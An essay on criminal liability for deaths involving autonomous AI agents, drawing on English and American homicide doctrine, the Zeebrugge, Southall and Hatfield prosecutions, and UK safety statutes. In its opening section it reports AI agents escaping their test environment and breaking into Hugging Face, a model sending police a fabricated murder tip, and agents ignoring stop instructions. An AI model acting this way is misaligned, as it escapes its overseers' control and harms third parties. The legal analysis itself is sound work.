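# Who can be criminally liable when an autonomous AI agent kills someone

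## What the law needs before a death becomes someone's crime

The law is unsettled on which people or companies, if any, a court can convict when an artificial intelligence (AI) system has played a part in killing someone. In a civil case, the victim's family sues for money, and the court need not find that anyone deserves punishment. A criminal conviction carries public blame and sometimes prison, so prosecutors have to prove more. Ordinary tools such as knives rarely make that difficult, because the person using them directly controls what they do. The difficulty comes with AI agents, which are AI systems that pursue a goal by taking actions without a person approving each step. A driverless car is an AI agent, and so is a program that a company leaves running overnight to test its computer network.

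An agent can be involved in a death in three ways. It can act on the world directly, as when a driverless car hits a pedestrian. It can mislead or fail a human operator who then makes the fatal mistake, for instance by handing back control of a car too late for the driver to brake. Or it can provide information or planning help to someone who already wants to kill. Kingston (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence and Legal Liability*, made a related distinction for civil claims between systems that recommend an action and systems that take one. It is much easier to prove that a system caused harm when it acted itself, because a recommendation needs somebody else to carry it out. Criminal fault, however, tends to be harder to establish when the machine does the killing itself, because the cause of death is clear but there may be no person nearby who did anything blameworthy.

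### Harmful actions that nobody requested

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of several of its models, with reduced safeguards, when they escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI described this in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) as evidence that agents can now take "dangerous actions that no human directed". Around 700 agents took part, according to an outside investigation cited in Slabe's *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm* (2026). Slabe, a former public-sector lawyer, argues that a human who did the same would have committed several crimes, but that no offence squarely fits when no human did it. That seems right for computer intrusion, because the usual offences require a person who means to get in and knows they have no permission.

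Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI had missed, and failed to act on, several earlier signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. Nobody died, but if someone had, those missed signs would matter a great deal in a homicide trial.

In a smaller case, Anthropic disclosed in October 2026 that one of its models had sent Philadelphia police a made-up tip about an unsolved murder. The model's task was to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). One of those pages belonged to a public site for information about unsolved killings. Police criticised the company for taking two months to report the incident, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026). Nobody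 had asked for a false tip, but using such a loose instruction on live websites made some sort of mishap fairly easy to predict.

An AI agent acting alone has probably killed people in war. *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) describes a Ukrainian test near Bakhmut, about two years earlier, in which ten drones that picked their own targets killed at least two soldiers. The evidence is thin. It comes from the drones' maker, who inferred the cause after piloted drones found a couple of bodies, according to InternetUA's *Україна провела випробування, під час якого повністю автономні дрони знищили російських військових* (2026).

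The evidence from Zaporizhzhia is better. On 6 July 2026 a small Russian drone heading for a petrol station there hit a wall and killed three civilians. Ukrainian investigators, who belong to one side in the war but were able to examine the wreck, concluded that Russia lets AI choose the final target, according to Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026), which summarises reporting by the New York Times. The drone's operators had picked a type of target, propane tanks, but no particular victim. Castellanos-Jankiewicz therefore doubts that international criminal law, which ties guilt to a human's intent in a specific attack, could hold them liable. Others hold that whoever launches such a weapon is responsible for what it hits. War has its own rules on killing, so neither incident settles what an ordinary criminal court would do.

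News coverage up to early December 2026 appears to contain no death outside war that investigators have blamed on an AI agent acting alone, though driverless cars have been present at fatal crashes. In Dallas in August 2026, a man died after colliding with a driverless Waymo taxi, but police said another car had hit him first and knocked him into it, according to CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026). This finding is tentative because ordinary traffic reports may include a clearer case that has gone unnoticed.

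### Act, cause and state of mind

To convict anyone of homicide, prosecutors must normally prove that the defendant caused the death by an act or omission and had the mens rea, or mental state, that the crime requires.

Liability is harder to establish for a failure to act than for an act, because a failure counts only where the defendant had a duty to act. That duty can come from a job, a contract, a family tie or having created the danger. In the English case of *Pittwood* (1902), a railway gatekeeper went to lunch and left a level-crossing gate open. A train hit a cart and killed a man, and the gatekeeper was guilty of manslaughter for neglecting his post. Someone whose job is to watch an AI agent and step in is in much the same position. A company that discovers, after selling a system, that it is dangerous may also have a duty because it created the danger, but that is more open to argument.

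A defendant causes a death only if it would not have happened without their conduct and nothing that came in between broke the chain of causation. In English law, the free, deliberate and informed act of another adult usually does break it. On that basis, the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, held in *Kennedy* (2007) that a dealer was not guilty of manslaughter when he prepared a syringe of heroin for a man who injected himself and died. So where an agent has helped a human killer, the killer's own choice will normally block a homicide charge against the company behind the agent. That leaves complicity, which is guilt for helping or encouraging a crime that another person commits. Just Security's *Artificial Guilt?*, a guide for practising lawyers, explains that American law requires the helper to take a positive step and to want the crime to succeed; knowing about it isn't enough.

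When the agent itself kills, the *Kennedy* rule doesn't apply by its terms, because it protects the choices of persons, and software is not a person. A defendant would more likely argue that nobody could have foreseen what the agent did. This is an argument against causation, and a stronger one against mens rea.

### From murder down to negligent homicide

Homicide offences are ranked by seriousness and differ mainly in the state of mind they require. The most serious in England is murder, which requires an intention to kill or to cause really serious injury. Somebody who sends an agent to kill is a murderer on ordinary principles, with the agent as the weapon. An engineer who hopes the system will work safely lacks that intention.

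In the United States, even a reckless killing can be murder. The Model Penal Code, a 1962 template that many US states have drawn on, treats it as murder when the recklessness is so extreme that it shows indifference to human life, and California has a similar idea called implied malice. The leading Californian case, *People v. Knoller*, concerned two large dogs that killed a neighbour in the hallway of a block of flats. Marjorie Knoller had not set them on anyone, but there had been about 30 earlier incidents of the dogs threatening people or getting out of control, several people had warned her, and she knew she was not strong enough to hold them. The California Supreme Court held in 2007 that implied malice requires awareness that one's conduct endangers another person's life. Awareness of a risk of serious injury is not enough, but the prosecution does not have to prove awareness of a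 high probability of death. The trial court then reinstated her murder conviction.

A dog is probably the closest thing in the old cases to an AI agent, because it acts by itself, its owner can't fully predict it, and its past behavior is evidence of what the owner knew. Just Security suggests that the equivalent for AI would be a developer who receives repeated, credible warnings of specific and serious harm and still refuses to add feasible safeguards. The warning signs before the Hugging Face intrusion would only partly meet that description, because they pointed to more break-outs, which don't by themselves show a risk of death.

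Below murder comes manslaughter. The English form that matters most here is gross negligence manslaughter, which needs no intention to harm and no awareness of the risk. The test comes from *R v Adomako*, which the House of Lords decided in 1994. An anaesthetist failed for several minutes to notice that a tube carrying oxygen to his patient had come loose, and the patient died. The prosecution must prove that

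- the defendant owed the victim a duty of care,
- the defendant breached that duty,
- the breach caused the death, and
- the breach was so bad, given the risk of death, that the jury considers it criminal.

The last step is nearly circular, since it tells jurors to convict if they think the conduct was criminal. The Lords accepted that this objection had some merit but kept the test.

Later decisions also require that a reasonable person in the defendant's position could have foreseen a serious and obvious risk of death, a requirement that could matter more for AI than anything in *Adomako* itself. In *R v Rose* (2017), the Court of Appeal quashed the conviction of an optometrist who had not properly examined the back of a boy's eyes, where she would have seen signs of the condition that killed him. The court assessed foreseeability using only what she actually knew, not what a proper examination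 would have told her. This is awkward for AI, because an engineer who never ran the test that would have exposed a lethal fault looks safer from conviction than one who ran it and ignored the result.

Most American states distinguish reckless killing from negligent killing, and the Model Penal Code's definitions are the usual starting point. A person is reckless if they consciously disregard a substantial and unjustifiable risk, in a way that grossly departs from how a law-abiding person would behave. A person is criminally negligent if they *should* have been aware of such a risk and their failure to notice it grossly departs from reasonable care. Under the Code, reckless killing is manslaughter, and negligent killing is the lesser crime of negligent homicide. Canadian courts convict on proof of wanton or reckless disregard for other people's lives or safety. The threshold is lower in France,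 where simple carelessness can be enough for involuntary homicide, although an individual who caused the death only indirectly must have committed a more serious fault.

The best-known attempt to use the recklessness standard against a manufacturer failed. Indiana prosecutors charged Ford with reckless homicide after three people died in a fuel-tank fire in a Ford Pinto, arguing that its executives knew of the design flaw and put cost first. The jury acquitted Ford in 1980. Just Security takes this as a sign of how hard it is to convict developers. The acquittal is some evidence of that, but juries don't give reasons and their verdicts don't bind other courts. The judge did let the case go to trial, so a manufacturer can at least face the charge.

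### The possible defendants

Seven candidates come up again and again after a death involving an AI agent:

- the AI agent itself;
- the user, who gave it the task;
- the supervising human, whose job was to watch it and step in;
- the engineer who designed, trained or tested the part that went wrong;
- the executive who approved the release or turned down a safety measure;
- the deployer, the company or person that put the system to work;
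- the developer, the company that built and trained it.

One company can be both developer and deployer if it runs its own model in its own product. The supervising human is usually the easiest to charge, because they were closest to the death and had a clear duty to pay attention. Weigend's *Forms of Robot Liability* gives two reasons why engineers are harder to charge. First, many people, often in different companies, contribute to one system, so investigators struggle to find the source of a fault, let alone a person to blame. Second, a system that learns may do something its makers could not have predicted even though they took every care. Executives may have known more about the overall risk than any engineer, but many steps separate their decisions from the death.

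### Why no court convicts the AI

No legal system can currently convict an AI of a crime. The European Parliament raised the idea of legal personhood for robots in 2017, and the European Commission left it out of the AI law it proposed in 2021. Some scholars think this is a mistake, or at least will become one.

The legal scholar Gabriel Hallevy set out three ways to deal with an offence by an AI, which Kingston summarises. The AI can be an innocent agent, like a child or an animal used to commit a crime, in which case whoever used it is guilty. A programmer or user can be liable because the offence was a natural and probable consequence of what they set running. Or the AI can be directly liable, if both the act and the mens rea are its own. Hallevy's example of direct liability is speeding, which requires no mens rea, so a self-driving car that exceeded the limit would meet every element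 of the offence. The example doesn't help much with a death, because homicide requires fault.

Ryan Abbott and Alex Sarch tried to fill that gap in *Punishing Artificial Intelligence* (2019). They argued that the law already attributes states of mind to companies and could likewise deem some AIs to have the "functional equivalent" of reasoning that shows too little regard for other people's interests. They ended up preferring changes to the liability of humans and companies. Monika Simmler and Nora Markwalder go further. They argue that societies base guilt on whom or what they expect to follow their norms, rather than on free will. If people come to expect robots to follow those norms, a robot's breach could call for a conviction, as a person's does.

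Weigend concedes that nobody can disprove a prediction of that kind, but argues that companies differ from machines. A company can decide freely through its managers, be deterred by the threat of a penalty, and pay its victims. Engineers can repair an AI by retraining it, but retributive punishment requires an offender that can feel the punishment and connect it with what it did. Weigend cites survey research in which a fairly large share of the public would punish robots, even though many respondents knew this would not serve the usual purposes of punishment.

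The practical objection to prosecuting an AI does not seem to depend on any theory about minds. An AI has no money or liberty to lose, so any real penalty would fall on its owner, and it would be simpler to prosecute the owner.

### Why a court can convict a company

A company has no mind or body either, as critics of corporate criminal liability point out. They also object that fines fall on shareholders, creditors and employees who did nothing wrong. Germany still has no full corporate criminal law; a draft with some criminal features failed in 2021 when the governing coalition could not agree on it. Weigend concedes that punishing companies owes more to pragmatism than to consistent theory. The practice appeals because large organisations spread responsibility so widely that a death can clearly be the company's doing without being any particular person's. One justification is that certain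 decision-makers' acts count as the company's own; a competing one is that the company is to blame for organising itself badly. Slabe adds that a conviction affects the people behind the company, whose capital and careers are at stake, and that a court can follow it with orders, such as withdrawing a model or rebuilding a compliance programme under supervision.

A company can be guilty in several ways. Under respondeat superior, the American rule, a company answers for crimes that its employees and other human agents commit in their work, at least partly to benefit it. Aggregation combines what several people in a company knew or did into one corporate fault. Under the identification doctrine, the traditional English rule, a company is guilty only if someone who counts as its directing mind is guilty. The UK's senior manager rule, which has covered all offences since June 2026, makes a company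 guilty of an offence that a senior manager commits within actual or apparent authority. An organisational-failure offence depends on how badly the organisation was run, whether or not any individual is guilty. A company commits a failure-to-prevent offence when someone linked to it commits a listed wrong, unless the company proves it had reasonable safeguards.

As Slabe points out, respondeat superior and the senior manager rule both require a human with a guilty mind, and an AI is neither an employee nor a manager. If an AI agent kills someone and everyone at the company was at worst a little careless, there is no human's crime to attribute to the company under either rule.

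## The Herald of Free Enterprise, Southall and Hatfield: why the manslaughter cases failed

English prosecutors failed to convict any of the companies involved in three transport disasters between 1987 and 2000 of manslaughter, even though inquiries and judges severely criticised how those companies had run dangerous operations. The main obstacle was the identification doctrine, which Parliament has since replaced for corporate manslaughter, in an Act of 2007, and loosened for other crimes, in 2026. The failed cases still matter because a fatal accident with an AI agent would probably resemble them, with many people in a large organisation each doing something slightly wrong.

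### Who counts as the company

The leading case on identification concerned the price of washing powder. In September 1969 a pensioner called Coane went to a Tesco supermarket in Northwich to buy a packet of Radiant, which a poster advertised at 2s. 11d. The shop had run out of the cut-price packets, and an assistant had refilled the shelf with ordinary ones the evening before without telling the manager, Mr Clement. Clement had not checked the shelf, but he signed a record that all special offers were in order. Coane had to pay 3s. 11d. and complained to an inspector. Magistrates fined Tesco £25 for the misleading price.

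Consumer law gave Tesco a defence if "another person" was at fault and the company itself had taken all reasonable precautions. The outcome depended on whether Clement's carelessness counted as Tesco's own. He managed about 60 staff but ranked below a branch inspector, an area controller, a regional director and the board.

In *Tesco Supermarkets Ltd. v. Nattrass* (1971), the House of Lords ruled for Tesco. Lord Reid reasoned that a company has no mind or hands, so it has to act through people. Most of them only work for the company, but a few act *as* the company, and it is guilty if one of those few has a guilty mind. Reid put the board, the managing director and "perhaps other superior officers" in this group. An employee doesn't belong to it just because he has some discretion in how to carry out orders. Reid extended the group only to people to whom the board has delegated part of its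 own job, with full discretion to act independently. Viscount Dilhorne would have limited it further, to people in actual control who take orders from nobody else in the company.

The prosecutor had warned the Lords that this doctrine would treat similar shops differently, using the example of three supermarkets in neighbouring towns, each with 60 employees. The owner runs the first, a company whose managing director works on the premises runs the second, and Tesco runs the third. If the person in charge of each shop made the same mistake, the first two defendants would be convicted and Tesco would be acquitted. An MP made a similar complaint in the Commons a few weeks after the ruling, according to Hansard (1971), and the minister replied that the decision had not significantly affected consumers' protection. The minister may have been right about price labels, since the magistrates had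 found that Tesco trained and supervised its managers properly, and Parliament had meant to spare careful employers. The doctrine did more damage when courts applied it to companies whose systems were at fault.

Oddly, it could also make a company harder to convict if the company automates a senior post. If a board gives one manager full discretion over the dispatch of its delivery vehicles, that manager might count as the company under Reid's extension. If the board gives the same job to an AI agent, nobody takes the manager's place, because Reid was describing living people whose guilt becomes the company's, and an agent has no guilt to attribute to it. No English court seems to have considered this consequence, but it follows fairly directly from Reid's reasoning.

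### The open bow doors

On 6 March 1987 the Herald of Free Enterprise left the Belgian port of Zeebrugge for Dover with 459 passengers and 80 crew. The bow doors, through which vehicles boarded, were still open. The bow was also low in the water because the crew had filled the forward ballast tanks to lower it to the port's ramp. As the ferry picked up speed outside the harbour, the sea poured onto the vehicle deck, which had no internal walls to hold it back, and the ship capsized within minutes. The Marine Accident Investigation Branch's *Flooding and capsize of ro-ro passenger ferry Herald of Free Enterprise* (2015) gives the death toll as 193; the official report of 1987 had confirmed 188.

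Several people could have prevented the capsize. Mark Stanley, the assistant boatswain, should have closed the bow doors but was asleep in his cabin. The boatswain, Terence Ayling, was probably the last man on the vehicle deck, and he left the doors open because he did not think closing them was his duty. Leslie Sabel, the first officer, had to make sure somebody closed them. He seems to have gone to his post on the bridge expecting Stanley to turn up. Captain David Lewry could not see the doors from the bridge and had no indicator to show whether they were closed. Under the company's standing orders, he could assume the ship was ready for sea if nobody reported a problem.

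Managers on shore had received warnings. A sister ship had sailed with its doors open in October 1983, also because its assistant boatswain had fallen asleep. In 1985 one of the company's captains asked for a light on the bridge to show whether the doors were shut. Managers treated the request as a joke, and one wrote back that the company already paid someone to do that. Mr Justice Sheen, who led the official inquiry, thought such lights might well have prevented the disaster. He blamed both the crew and everyone concerned in management, and wrote that a "disease of sloppiness" had infected the company from top to bottom.

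If an AI agent had been in charge of the doors and had failed to close them, Stanley would not have been at fault, and prosecutors would have lost the easiest person to charge. That would leave a captain who took silence as a sign that all was well, and managers who turned down a cheap way of checking. Anyone who deploys an agent with no reliable signal of what it has done, and assumes that it would report a problem, is repeating the ferry company's arrangement.

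### Why the court would not add the faults together

Prosecutors were slow to charge anyone. The inquest coroner thought that a company could not commit manslaughter, and relatives of the dead challenged him in the High Court in *R v HM Coroner for East Kent, ex parte Spooner*. Lord Justice Bingham tentatively thought that a company could, but said that the case against it had to rest on evidence of its own guilt, and that prosecutors could not build that case by adding together the failings of various employees. In October 1987 the inquest jury returned 187 verdicts of unlawful killing. The Director of Public Prosecutions, who had earlier decided against manslaughter charges, then ordered a police investigation. In June 1989 he charged seven individuals and the operating company, by then called P&O European Ferries (Dover) Ltd.

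The company first argued that manslaughter meant the killing of one human being by another. The trial judge, Mr Justice Turner, rejected this in 1990. Since courts had accepted that a company could have a state of mind, he saw nothing incongruous in a company committing an unlawful killing. He thought the old law books probably defined homicide as a killing *by a human being* to exclude deaths caused by animals and objects with no direct human part in them. Until 1846, the owner of such an animal or object had to forfeit it to the Crown as a "deodand". Turner added that any crime must be committed by or through a human being. That helped anyone prosecuting a company, but it would be a problem for a prosecutor whose only culprit was an AI agent.

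The ruling established that companies could face the charge. The trial itself collapsed on 19 October 1990, when Turner directed the jury to acquit the company and the five most senior individuals. Neither of the remaining defendants was convicted. Turner's reasoning on the company, together with Bingham's in *Spooner*, goes like this:

1. A company acts and thinks only through the people who count as its directing mind.
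2. It is therefore guilty of manslaughter only if one of those people is personally guilty of manslaughter.
3. A court must judge each person on their own conduct and knowledge. Evidence against one defendant cannot strengthen the case against another.
4. Lesser faults by several people therefore remain lesser faults, however many there are.
5. The evidence could not show that any one of the senior defendants had committed manslaughter, so there was no guilt to attribute to the company.

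The third step is clearly right for two human defendants. If a nurse and a doctor each make a small mistake, no court should add the nurse's mistake to the doctor's in order to convict the doctor of a large one. The step is less convincing for a company, because what its directors know is, in an ordinary sense, what the company knows. But the second step is decisive. If a company can be guilty only through a single guilty person, combining the faults of several people cannot make it guilty, even if they are all directors who count as the company. As the Law Gazette, a magazine for solicitors, explained, a company was not guilty if several directors each knew only some of the facts that together made a risk obvious. Some American courts have allowed this kind of adding up, for example in a case against a gas company.

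The English position is defensible, because manslaughter is a serious label and aggregation could attach it to a company in which nobody did anything a jury would call gross. But organising work so that nobody sees the whole danger can itself be a gross failure, and the doctrine gave companies no reason to avoid it. An association of the ferry victims' families pointed out that a board could protect itself by making none of its members responsible for safety, since no directing mind would then have failed in that duty.

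An AI developer could easily end up in the same position unintentionally. Its testers might know that a model sometimes ignores an instruction to stop, while its sales staff know that a customer plans to connect the model to heavy machinery. If neither group tells the other, nobody in the company knows that the system could kill someone. *Rose* makes prosecution harder still, because the Court of Appeal assessed foreseeability only by what the optometrist actually knew. Each person's ignorance is therefore a defence for that person and, through them, for the company.

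The prosecution's case against P&O had a second weakness, which accounts of the trial tend to leave out. The law at the time required each defendant to have failed to consider an obvious and serious risk, or to have seen the risk and gone ahead anyway. Turner would not let the jury infer that the risk was obvious from the fact that the ship sank. It had to be a risk that would have occurred to a reasonably prudent person in the defendant's job. The company's own captains testified that it had never occurred to them. Witnesses from other shipping lines described different precautions, but none of them called the Herald's system obviously dangerous. So the company might have been acquitted even if the judge had allowed aggregation. A prosecution over an AI system could fail for the same reason. If every developer skips the same test, a jury will find it hard to say that skipping it was grossly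 negligent, even if the identification doctrine is removed.

### Lyme Bay: a company small enough to convict

In March 1993 four teenagers died on a canoeing trip in Lyme Bay, on England's south coast. They were staying at an activity centre run by a company called OLL Ltd. The previous year, two departing instructors had written to its managing director, Peter Kite, to warn him that somebody could die if he did not improve safety. In December 1994 a jury convicted Kite of manslaughter. The company's conviction followed automatically because he was plainly its directing mind. OLL was the first company convicted of manslaughter under English law.

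According to Godalming College's *History of corporate manslaughter*, the judge fined the company £60,000 and sentenced Kite to three years in prison, which the Court of Appeal later cut to two. The jury could not agree on a verdict for the centre's manager, Joseph Stoddart, and he was not convicted. As the Law Gazette noted, Stoddart and Kite were the only people with managerial control, which made the case unusually simple.

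OLL was not obviously worse run than the ferry company. Each had received a warning about the danger that later killed people. OLL's warning reached a person whom the law treated as the company itself, while the ferry company's went to managers who may not have had that status and who could each leave the problem to somebody else. The few other companies later convicted of manslaughter under the old rule were all small.

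This would have made an AI start-up whose founder approves every release much easier to convict than a large laboratory with separate teams for training, testing and deployment. Size would not have protected a laboratory whose chief executive personally overruled a specific warning about a risk to life.

### Southall: negligence needs no guilty mind but still needs a person

The next case arose from a rail crash at Southall, in west London. On 19 September 1997 a high-speed train from Swansea to London ran past warning signals and hit a freight train that was crossing its path. Seven passengers died and 151 people were injured. Two systems on the high-speed train could have prevented the crash, but both were switched off. They were the Automatic Warning System, in common use since the 1950s, and the newer Automatic Train Protection, which the operator, Great Western Trains, was trying out.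 The driver, who was alone in the cab, knew that neither was working. He remembered a green signal and then a red one, but not the two yellow warnings in between. According to the Railway Gazette, he had been packing his bag.

The Irish Times' *Rail system and driver both blamed* reports that the official inquiry into the Southall crash called the driver's "unexplained inattention" the primary cause. But the inquiry ranked failures by Great Western and by Railtrack, which owned the track, as equally potent. Prosecutors charged the driver and Great Western with manslaughter but did not charge any director. The trial judge ruled that the company could be convicted only through the guilt of someone the law treated as its directing mind, and a train driver is far too junior to qualify. That ended the manslaughter case against the company. The driver was not convicted either.

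The Attorney General then asked the appeal judges to settle the law for future cases. He made a good argument that prosecutors did not need the identification doctrine for gross negligence manslaughter. The doctrine existed to attribute a person's state of mind to the company, and since *Adomako* in 1994 the offence had not required any particular state of mind. On his argument, Great Western itself owed its passengers a safe system for running trains, and a jury could decide whether it had grossly failed to provide one.

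In *Attorney General's Reference No 2 of 1999* (2000), the Court of Appeal agreed that prosecutors can prove gross negligence manslaughter without evidence of the defendant's state of mind. But it held that the identification doctrine also determines whose conduct counts as the company's, so a company can be convicted only if the court can attribute to it the gross negligence of an identified individual. The court also rejected two fallback arguments: that a jury could infer that some senior employee was guilty without identifying who, and that several minor management failures could add up to gross negligence.

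The Attorney General had relied heavily on *Meridian*, a 1995 Privy Council case in which an investment officer bought shares for his company without its board's knowledge and failed to make the disclosure the law required. Lord Hoffmann held that the officer's knowledge was the company's, because the disclosure law would otherwise be useless. Whose knowledge counts as the company's therefore depends on the statute's purpose. But gross negligence manslaughter is judge-made law, with no statute to interpret, and the Court of Appeal treated *Meridian* as leaving the ordinary rule for manslaughter unchanged.

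The judges' answer on principle seems rather weak. A company can fail to do something without any single person grossly failing to do it. The train could leave with both systems off and one man in the cab without anyone at Great Western having committed a crime. The judges had a stronger argument that the change was for Parliament to make. In 1996 the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, had published a draft bill that would make companies liable for management failure without the need to identify a guilty individual. That bill would have been unnecessary if the Attorney General were right.

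Southall is probably the closest of these cases to an accident with a supervised AI agent, if one imagines the agent driving the train. The company switched off an automatic safeguard, kept the service running and relied on one person to notice when something went wrong. Prosecutors charged that person but none of his superiors.

### Hatfield: two companies and one broken rail

On 17 October 2000 an express from London to Leeds derailed near Hatfield at about 115 miles an hour when a cracked rail broke up under it, killing four people. Engineers had known for months that the rail was in bad condition, and a replacement lay beside the track, but nobody had fitted it or made trains slow down. Railtrack owned the line, and a division of the engineering firm Balfour Beatty maintained it.

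In 2003 prosecutors charged both companies and several of their managers with manslaughter. Network Rail had by then taken over Railtrack and stood trial in its place. The manslaughter charge against Network Rail ended in 2004, before the trial. In July 2005 the judge, Mr Justice Mackay, directed the jury to acquit Balfour Beatty and the individual managers of manslaughter. As in the earlier trials, the company could not be convicted of manslaughter without a guilty person at the top.

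On the safety charges, however, Balfour Beatty pleaded guilty, and the jury convicted Network Rail but acquitted the managers. Mackay said the failings were among the worst examples of sustained negligence in a high-risk industry that he had seen. He fined Network Rail £3.5 million and Balfour Beatty £10 million, which the Court of Appeal later reduced to £7.5 million.

Hatfield was more complicated because two companies shared the job, as is nearly always true of AI deployments. The owner could say that it paid a contractor to look after the track, and the contractor could say that the owner controlled the trains. This didn't help either company with the safety charges, because each had its own duty. A developer and a deployer can blame each other in the same way. The developer can say that its customer misused the agent, and the deployer can say that it bought a faulty one.

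### The charge that worked

The successful charges were under the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974. Section 3 requires employers to ensure, "so far as is reasonably practicable", that their business does not expose non-employees to health or safety risks. Section 2 gives employees similar protection. Great Western pleaded guilty to the section 3 offence after the manslaughter case failed. The judge fined it £1.5 million for what he called "a serious fault of senior management". According to The Independent, that was the highest fine under the Act at the time.

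In such a prosecution, the prosecutor first has to prove that the company's activities exposed people to a real risk, as opposed to a trivial or fanciful one. Nobody has to have died, because the offence is the exposure to risk, though a death is often good evidence of that risk. The House of Lords decided in *Chargot* (2008) that the prosecutor does not have to prove exactly which precaution the company should have taken. Under section 40, the company then has to prove that it was not reasonably practicable to do more than it did. It has to prove this only on the balance of probabilities, but if it fails, it is convicted.

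Defendants have objected that this reverses the presumption of innocence. The Court of Appeal disagreed in *Davies* (2002), largely because the offences are regulatory and apply to people who chose to run a risky business and who know far better than a prosecutor what precautions they could have taken.

Since a 1949 case about a coal mine, courts have decided what is reasonably practicable by weighing the risk against the money, time and trouble of removing it. A defendant escapes liability only if these would have been grossly disproportionate to the risk. It is hard to see how the ferry company could have passed this test. A few lights on the bridge would have cost very little compared with the danger of sending a full ferry to sea with its doors open.

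The identification doctrine does not apply to a company's health and safety duties. British Steel tried to rely on it after a steel platform collapsed and killed a worker, arguing that its senior management had taken reasonable care and that any fault lay with people further down. Lord Justice Steyn said that such a defence would "drive a juggernaut through the legislative scheme", in a passage that the Court of Appeal quoted in the Southall case. The duty belongs to the company, which breaks the law if it exposes people to a risk it could reasonably have prevented, whoever inside it was to blame.

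### Would the 1974 Act reach an AI agent?

For a company that runs an AI agent in its own business, the answer is very probably yes. Suppose a warehouse firm lets an agent direct its forklifts, and one crushes a visiting lorry driver. Moving goods around the warehouse is part of the firm's business, whether people or software decide the route. The prosecutor would have to show that the arrangement exposed visitors to a real risk. The firm would then have to prove that it could not reasonably have done more, for example by keeping visitors out of the forklifts' area, capping their speed or fitting a separate emergency stop that the agent could not override.

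The reverse burden matters more when an AI agent kills someone than in an ordinary workplace accident, because often nobody can explain why an AI model did what it did. That uncertainty helps the defence in a manslaughter trial, where the prosecutor has to prove gross fault beyond reasonable doubt. Under the 1974 Act it mostly hurts the company, which cannot easily show that it took every reasonable precaution against a system it did not understand. The company might even have to explain why it used an agent for the job at all.

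The company's best defence would be that nobody could have foreseen what the agent did. In *HTM* (2006) two road workers died when they moved a lighting tower with its mast raised and it touched a power line. The Court of Appeal allowed their employer to put evidence to the jury that it had trained them properly and could not have predicted what they did. A deployer could make the same argument about an agent that had passed careful testing and then ignored its instructions. But this defence gets weaker as more incidents occur. After the Hugging Face break-in and the false tip to the Philadelphia police, a company would struggle to persuade a jury that it did not know agents sometimes act outside their instructions, though it could still argue that the particular danger was new.

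It is less clear how far the Act covers a developer that only supplies the agent. Section 3 is one of two routes that seem possible. Designing and testing an agent is part of the developer's business, and if the model runs on the developer's own servers, everything it does for customers arguably is too. In *Associated Octel* (1996) the House of Lords upheld a chemical company's conviction after an independent contractor's worker was burned while repairing a tank at its plant, because the repair was part of the company's own undertaking. So a business cannot shed its duty just by bringing in someone else. This applies most naturally to the deployer, which has brought in the developer's product. A developer would reply that the customer's warehouse is the customer's undertaking.

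The other route is section 6, which applies to anyone who designs, makes, imports or supplies an "article for use at work". They must make sure, again so far as is reasonably practicable, that it is safe when people use it at work, and carry out whatever testing that requires. The Act defines such articles as machinery, equipment and appliances, and their components. This clearly includes a warehouse robot and probably includes the software built into it. An agent that a customer reaches over the internet does not fit the definition well, and no reported case appears to decide the point. A supplier is also not liable under section 6 for dangers it shows were not reasonably foreseeable. The Act is mainly about activities in Great Britain, and many of the leading developers build their models in the United States, so a British importer or customer would be much easier to prosecute.

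Individuals can also commit offences under the Act. Employees must take reasonable care for anyone their work affects, which would cover an employee who stopped paying attention while supervising an agent. A director or manager is guilty alongside the company if its offence happened with their consent or connivance, or through their neglect, and can go to prison for up to two years. Someone who runs an agent at home for private purposes owes no duty under section 3.

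A conviction under section 3 is for exposing people to a risk, though, not for killing them. The Independent reported that the record fine after Southall did not satisfy those close to the victims, and that Great Western's chief executive had stayed away from the hearing on legal advice. Prosecutors could prove this charge against a large company, but it was not the one bereaved families wanted, and pressure for a new homicide offence continued until Parliament passed one in 2007.

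## Britain's corporate manslaughter Act and the senior manager rule of 2026

Parliament passed the *Corporate Manslaughter and Corporate Homicide Act 2007* so that a jury could convict a company of killing someone without first finding a guilty director. The offence came into force in April 2008 and depends on how the organisation was run. Since June 2026 prosecutors have also been able to use the senior manager rule, which covers offences of every kind. That rule requires a guilty senior manager and applies however well the organisation was run.

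### What prosecutors have to prove under the 2007 Act

An organisation is guilty if the way it manages or organises its activities causes a death and amounts to a gross breach of a duty of care it owed the victim. The way its senior management runs those activities must also be a substantial element in the breach. At the warehouse firm from the end of the last section, for example, an AI agent directs the forklifts, and one of them crushes a visiting lorry driver.

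The Act covers corporations, police forces, listed government departments, and any partnership, trade union or employers' association that has employees. A corporation can be liable wherever it was incorporated. The fatal injury must normally happen in the UK, but the bad management behind it can happen elsewhere, so the Act is better suited to prosecuting foreign AI developers than the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974. A Californian developer could be guilty over a death in Leeds, although a British court might struggle to collect a fine if the company had no assets in the UK. The offence does not apply to individuals, so a hobbyist who gave away a dangerous agent would have to be charged with ordinary manslaughter.

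The organisation must have owed the victim a duty of care under the ordinary law of negligence, and the judge decides whether it did. The relevant duties include those of an employer to its workers, of an occupier to visitors, and of anyone who supplies goods or services, carries on a commercial activity or uses "any plant, vehicle or other thing". The warehouse firm plainly owed the driver several of these. A developer that only supplied the agent is a harder case. It counts as a supplier even if it gave the agent away and even if section 6 of the 1974 Act does not cover online software, but the 2007 Act creates no new duties. The judge would have to accept that, under negligence law, a developer owes a duty of care to a stranger killed by its customer's agent, and no English court seems to have decided that.

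The Act excludes some duties, including those the Ministry of Defence owes in combat and hazardous training. As worded, this exemption protects the ministry but not its suppliers, so a company whose autonomous drone killed a bystander on a British test range might still be liable.

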